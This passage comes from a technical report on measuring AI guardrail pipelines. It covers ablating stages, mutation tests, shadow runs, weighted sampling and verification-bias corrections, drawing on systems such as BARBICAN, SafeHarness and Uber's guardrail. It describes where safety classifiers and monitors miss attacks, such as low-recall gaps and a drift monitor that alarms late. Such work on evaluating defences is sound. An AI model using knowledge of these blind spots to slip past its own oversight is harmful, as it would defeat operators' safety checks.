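The same question arises for *MCP-Guard* (2025), another routed defence in the survey. It uses pattern matching, then a neural detector, then a language model that arbitrates, partly to reduce false positives. If an engineer removed the arbitrator, most of the added errors would probably be false positives if the inputs it would have judged were blocked, and missed attacks if they were allowed. Reporting only the change in recall could therefore make the arbitrator look useless in the first case and essential in the second.

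Other evaluations compare complete systems. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a four-layer defence for AI agents. In one set-up, the defence reduced the share of unsafe runs from 51% to 29%, while a simple filter around the agent reduced it to 47%. This comparison helps an operator choose between the two systems, but it doesn't show which of the four layers are necessary.

### When one verdict affects the next request

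With constant substitution, the limit on a stage's influence assumes that its verdict on one request doesn't affect which later requests it receives. That assumption can fail in pipelines that adjust themselves as they run.

*SafeHarness* is one of them. It tracks the agent's last 20 actions, and if more than 30% broke a rule, it sends every later action to a language model to check. If an engineer fixed one layer's verdict to "malicious", the system would soon check everything more strictly, and the test result would reflect both the layer's verdicts and the stricter checks.

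BARBICAN showed how large this effect can be. Once more than 62.5% of a user's requests have failed to get through, the gateway lowers its thresholds for that user. The test sent all 25,000 prompts as a single user. In the normal run, only about 42% failed to get through, so the rule never applied.

Then the researchers made the enforcement step block everything that reached it. The simulated user crossed the limit before the first measured prompt, and the thresholds stayed low throughout. The number of prompts sent to the neural classifier doubled to 14,944, and 13,934 final decisions changed.

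To measure only the verdicts, an engineer can instead recalculate each decision from the logs of a normal run, keeping the routing unchanged. This works only if the logs record every value the later rules use. The engineer can also reset the system's memory before each request, but this also removes the protection against repeated attacks.

### An automated test

BARBICAN's classifier ran on corrupted text throughout the recorded evaluation, but the fault was not apparent from the gateway's accuracy, precision or recall. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore propose an automatic check that runs whenever developers change the software. It is based on mutation testing, in which developers insert deliberate faults, called mutants, to see whether their tests detect them. Here there are two mutants, each of which returns the same verdict for every input.

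The procedure is simple in outline:

1. Run a fixed set of prompts through the pipeline with the stage's verdict set to "malicious".
2. Run the same prompts with the verdict set to "benign".
3. Compare the final decisions.
4. Raise an alarm if the verdict makes no difference.

Testing what a later stage contributes can reveal a stage that uses computing time but doesn't affect the outcome. However, the test missed faults when the researchers tried it, and BARBICAN's results suggest several reasons why such a test can fail.

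The result of such a test depends on the cut-off. The constants differed on 152 of BARBICAN's 25,000 prompts (about 0.6%), so a test that required only one difference would have passed the classifier, while one that required differences on at least 1% of prompts would have failed it. But a late stage that corrects very few decisions can still be valuable if each correction prevents serious harm, so no single cut-off suits every stage.

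The test also replaces the detector's answers with constants, so it cannot measure how good those answers are. The constants gave different results on 152 prompts with the faulty classifier and on 151 after the repair, and the one-prompt change came from an unstable score elsewhere in the gateway. The developers needed a different check to find the fault, which compared the tokens the classifier received in use with those from its training. After the repair, the tokens matched exactly on 20 sample texts.

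The results also depend on the test prompts. With only the 4,481 prompts from public collections, the developers would have found one difference instead of 152. A stage that detects one rare type of attack would look useless in any test set without that type.

Counting the differences by label makes the test more informative. If R contains only attacks, as BARBICAN's did, a better detector cannot reduce false positives, so the operator has to change the release rule or the routing. If R contains many benign requests, a better detector could help, and the operator can use a transplant to find out how much.

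## Running the skipped checks on a sample or after the block

An operator can refuse a request at once and still find out what the later stages would have returned. The service sends the refusal, then does a shadow run: it runs the skipped checks and records their verdicts without letting them affect the request. It can do this for every early block or a random sample, either right after the refusal or weeks later from stored copies.

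### Finishing the checks after the refusal

Background completion covers every early block. After stage A blocks a request, the service:

1. sends the refusal to the user;
2. puts a copy of the request in a low-priority queue, with the conversation history and documents that the later stages would have received;
3. runs B and C on the copy, and runs C even if B also blocks it;
4. records each stage's score, verdict and software version, with a separate mark for any check that failed or never ran.

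At the invented service, running the skipped checks after every block uses up the 14.5 minutes of computing a day that early blocks save. That computing costs about 48 cents a day at $2 an hour, and attackers and legitimate users still get their refusals sooner. The skipped checks return their verdicts within seconds, so a severity rating from C can still count towards suspending an account.

Finishing every check takes much more work during an attack. If 99,000 extra attacks arrive in a day, it adds about 17 hours of work, and early blocks no longer protect the service from overload. The operator therefore needs to cap the queue. Above the cap, the service should drop requests at random and record what share it kept. If it dropped the latest arrivals instead, the records would mostly cover the start of each wave.

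Some blocked prompts cannot be run through the skipped checks later. Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents, described in *Persona Guardrail*, rejects prompts above a length limit before its guard model runs. These prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic. The guard model could process them afterwards only if engineers gave the copy running in the background a higher limit.

Skipped output checks are harder to run because a refused request has no answer to check. The main model has to write one, so for the password request the service may produce the program it refused to supply. The model must write the answer in isolation, with no route to the user, no working tools and no access to the conversation's memory. After the output check runs, the service can keep the verdict and delete the answer.

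Running the skipped output checks takes far more computing time than finishing the input checks, because the main model must first answer each blocked request. If the invented service added an output check and each answer took ten seconds to write, its 1,444 daily blocks would need four hours of the main model's time. The results are less reliable for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and it may act differently with simulated tools than it would in real use. Answering the blocked requests also shows how often the main model would have refused them on its own.

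### Running them on a random sample

Sampling makes more sense for checks that use a lot of compute and for anything people have to read. The service draws a random number for each early block and runs the later stages if the number falls below the sampling rate. It records the verdicts and the rate, which the operator needs to calculate totals.

Stage A blocks 599 requests a day, so a 2% sample gives about 12 a day, or 359 in 30 days. Running B and C on all of them takes about five minutes a month. If C agrees with 257 of the 359 blocks (71.6%), the margin of error at 95% confidence is

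1.96 × √(0.716 × 0.284 / 359) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points either side. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests.

The formula assumes that the sampled requests are independent. If one attacker sends 500 slightly different copies of a prompt, about ten will enter the sample and be counted as ten independent results. The operator can group such copies when calculating the margin, which makes it wider. Uber's team limits how many examples any one source can contribute to its evaluation data. Such a limit makes requests from busy sources less likely to be selected, so the weights must be adjusted to account for it.

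### From the sample to the total

Inverse-probability weighting turns sample counts into totals. A request selected with probability π stands for 1/π requests, so the estimated total is

Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if sampled request i has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. At a flat rate of 2%, each sampled request counts as 50. The 257 agreements become 12,850, close to the true 12,870 for the month.

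Weighting also lets the operator sample some requests more heavily than others, for example 1% of the blocks from A's strong patterns and 5% of those from its weak ones.

| Patterns | Blocks in 30 days | Sampled | C would clear | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13,170 | 132 | 21 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Weak | 4,800 | 240 | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| All | 17,970 | 372 | 171 | | 5,100 |

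*Invented example: A's blocks sampled at two rates.*

With the weights applied, C overrules 5,100 of 17,970 blocks, or 28%. Leaving them out would overstate the share as 46%, or 171 of 372. For the weak patterns, where the operator most needs an answer, the margin of error falls from 9.7 points at the flat rate to 6.1.

Rare attack types need much higher sampling rates. If A blocks three attacks of some type each day, a 2% sample would contain fewer than two of them a month on average, and would have a 16% chance of containing none. Checking all 90 takes 77 seconds of computing. The operator can do this only for types that can be identified from A's record, for instance by the pattern that matched.

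Pinterest uses weighted sampling to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that the system has run daily for more than a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and affects only the chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected items according to the written policy, and the estimate divides by each item's selection probability. The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even if the safety models rate it as harmless. Without that, no weight could make up for the items left out.

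Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate unstable, because a single violation among the rarely sampled items gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is each item's weight. The 372 blocks in the table have an effective size of about 229. This understates the estimate's precision, because the operator knows exactly how many blocks of each type there were.

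### Replaying stored requests

In a replay, the service stores blocked requests and an engineer runs the later stages on them offline. This adds no load at busy times, and the engineer can repeat it with new thresholds or a different detector. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls automated systems "backtestable" because anyone can run them on past cases and usually knows exactly which inputs the systems received.

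That holds only if the service stored every input. The judge may have read earlier turns of the conversation or a document that has since changed. If the request for a password stealer was the fifth message in a long discussion of a novel, C could reach a different verdict when given only that message.

The checks may also have changed. If C has been updated, the replay shows what the new version returns, and the old one may no longer be available. Even a different processor can change some verdicts, as happened with BARBICAN's late classifier. To measure such effects, the engineer can also replay some requests that reached C at the time and compare the new verdicts with the recorded ones. Early exit did not skip C for these requests, so any differences must come from changed software or missing context. Uber's policy snapshots help with this problem. When engineers put a policy into use,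 they copy its lists of allowed and blocked purposes into a version that later edits do not change.

Storing blocked requests raises privacy questions that a background run mostly avoids. In a month, A blocks 17,970 requests, about 2,970 of them from legitimate users, who may have pasted in medical details or a colleague's emails. Storing only the 2% sample cuts the total to 359. Uber's engineers keep only a sample of content for debugging, with sensitive material reduced or removed, access restricted and a deletion date set. However, removing details can change a verdict, because a detector may react to an account number or a block of encoded text.

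### Shadow runs before a launch

Uber and Anthropic have both used shadow runs to test a safeguard before it could block requests. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate for Constitutional Classifiers++ from one such run. Uber first runs a new policy on a sample of live traffic without affecting users, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the current policy. If the new policy passes, it starts blocking on a limited scale. A person must approve every activation, and engineers can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

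If engineers connect a new judge as a shadow check behind stage A, it receives none of the 599 requests that A blocks each day, so its results describe only the traffic that A lets through. To compare the judge with A, they have to copy requests to it before A makes its decision.

### Agreement is not accuracy

C may be wrong whether it agrees with A or not. In the invented example, C agrees with 71.6% of A's blocks, but 83.5% of A's blocks are attacks, so an operator who took C's verdict as the truth would underestimate A's precision by about 12 percentage points.

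For unlabelled examples from live traffic, Uber's team uses a stronger model to judge whether the agent should have accepted the request, without showing the model the guardrail's verdict. The team investigates disagreements between the model and the guardrail rather than counting them as errors. Reviewers then decide the correct verdict for the disagreements and for a sample of the agreements.

Applied to the 359 sampled blocks, this method would send reviewers all 102 disagreements and, say, 50 of the 257 agreements. They would find about 54 attacks among the disagreements and 48 among the agreements. Each reviewed agreement stands for 257 / 50 = 5.14, so the estimate of A's precision is

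(54 + 48 × 5.14) / 359 = 84%

Reviewing only the disagreements and assuming every agreement was correct would give 87%, because this misses the benign requests that both A and C block. Once people have identified the attacks, the recovered verdicts also allow estimates of each check's unique catches and Shapley value.

An operator can also correct for C's mistakes with a formula that Dobi and colleagues use for their language-model labels:

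true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of attacks that C flags, and f is the share of benign requests that it flags. Among A's blocks, C flags 410 of the 500 attacks and 19 of the 99 benign requests, so r is 0.82 and f is 0.19. With these rates, the formula gives the correct answer, 83.5%. But C flags only 71% of attacks in general and well under 1% of benign requests, and with those rates the formula gives an impossible 101%. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their labeller's error rates on a subsample of the same data.

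### Verification bias

Doctors who evaluate a diagnostic test have a similar problem. Only a definitive examination such as a biopsy can confirm the disease, and doctors are more likely to order one for patients who test positive. This creates verification bias, which usually makes the test seem to detect more cases than it does.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the test detects 60 of them. Doctors verify 80% of patients with a positive result and 40% of those with a negative one. They confirm 48 of the detected cases and 16 of the missed ones, so the test appears to detect 48 out of 64, or 75%. Arifin and Yusof (2025) simulated this situation in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* and found the same inflated figure.

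Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative results, and applies each share to all the patients with that result. If D means having the disease and the probabilities of D come from verified patients only, then

recall = P(+)P(D | +) / [P(+)P(D | +) + P(−)P(D | −)]

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer here: 48 / 0.8 = 60 detected cases and 16 / 0.4 = 40 missed ones.

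The correction can be large. Arifin and Yusof applied it to data on a liver scan, for which doctors had verified 344 of 650 patients, and recall fell from 0.895 to 0.836. For a breast examination using transmitted light, with only 88 of 900 patients verified, recall fell from 0.788 to 0.292. With so few verified patients, the corrected figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.45.

A safety team that reviews mainly blocked requests makes the same mistake. Suppose the invented service reviews every block and 1% of the requests it lets through. In 30 days, reviewers find 25,500 attacks among the blocks and 45 among the allowed requests. Recall appears to be 25,500 / 25,545, or 99.8%. But reviewers saw only 1 in 100 allowed requests, so each of the 45 should count as 100. That makes 4,500 missed attacks and lowers recall to its true value of 85%.

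Precision doesn't need this correction if reviewers choose blocks at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a medical review, explains that the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased when verification depends only on the test result, but becomes biased if other information about the patient also influences who is verified. This could happen in a safety pipeline if staff reviewed the blocks that users complained about.

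The method of Begg and Greenes can allow for such influences only if they are recorded. According to *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the method assumes that the disease affects who gets verified only through the test result and other recorded information. This assumption holds if blocks are drawn for review at random at a known rate, but fails if a reviewer picks those that "look odd". *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, which suits a pipeline where the chance of review depends on the combined verdicts of A, B and C.

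### Sampling early allows

A sample of early blocks contains no attacks that A cleared, so an operator that wants to count missed attacks has to sample early allows as well.

Suppose again that A clears 90,000 requests a day, including 100 attacks, 70 of which B or C would catch. A 2% sample contains 1,800 requests a day and takes 25.5 minutes to check. In 30 days, B and C would catch 42 attacks in the sample, which gives an estimate of 2,100 among all the requests A cleared, plus or minus about 640.

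If B and C flagged harmless requests as often as they do on the rest of the traffic, they would flag about 270 in the sample, and only about one flag in seven would be an attack. People therefore have to check the flags before counting them. The sample would also contain 18 attacks that neither B nor C detects, so the estimate is a minimum.

The block rate doesn't reveal these attacks, because they are counted as allowed traffic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, without new labels. The test added ten kinds of harmful content, one at a time, to traffic guarded by Llama Guard 3, a public classifier from Meta. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the added content typically made up 11.5% of the traffic. A service where attacks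 are 1% of traffic would still need random samples to find smaller problems, though the monitor could help decide when to take more.

### Outcomes that a block prevents

An unverified patient in a medical study still either has the disease or doesn't, but some decisions prevent the outcome that would have shown whether they were right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where we learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. D'Amour met the same problem with small loans. He could check an AI system's rejections of applicants whom loan officers had accepted, because those applicants had either repaid or defaulted. Nobody could know whether the applicants the officers rejected would have repaid.

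An early block also prevents us from seeing what would have happened after an answer. Running C later recovers C's verdict, but it can't show what the user would have done with the program. This hardly matters for many attacks, because the request shows what the user wants. It matters more when the harm depends on the person, as with someone who may or may not be writing a novel.

Without the outcomes, the operator can still calculate limits. If nobody could tell which of the 170 requests that C would clear were attacks, letting C overrule A could cause anything from 170 fewer errors a day to 170 more. The range that D'Amour derives for two systems is

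(1 + ℓ) × P(the live system refuses and the other accepts)

where ℓ is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful acceptance. With equal costs, this comes to 0.34% of requests, or 340 a day, the distance between the two extremes.

Weighting can't narrow the range, because blocked requests have no chance of producing an outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. Some judges release more defendants than others, and the outcomes of those extra releases help evaluate stricter policies. A filter with one fixed threshold has no such differences unless the operator creates them, for example by suspending A's block for 1% of the requests that match its weak patterns and letting them continue to B and C. Over 30 days, that would let through at most 21 legitimate requests and 9 attacks. An operator might accept that risk for spam templates, but not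 for requests about nerve agents.
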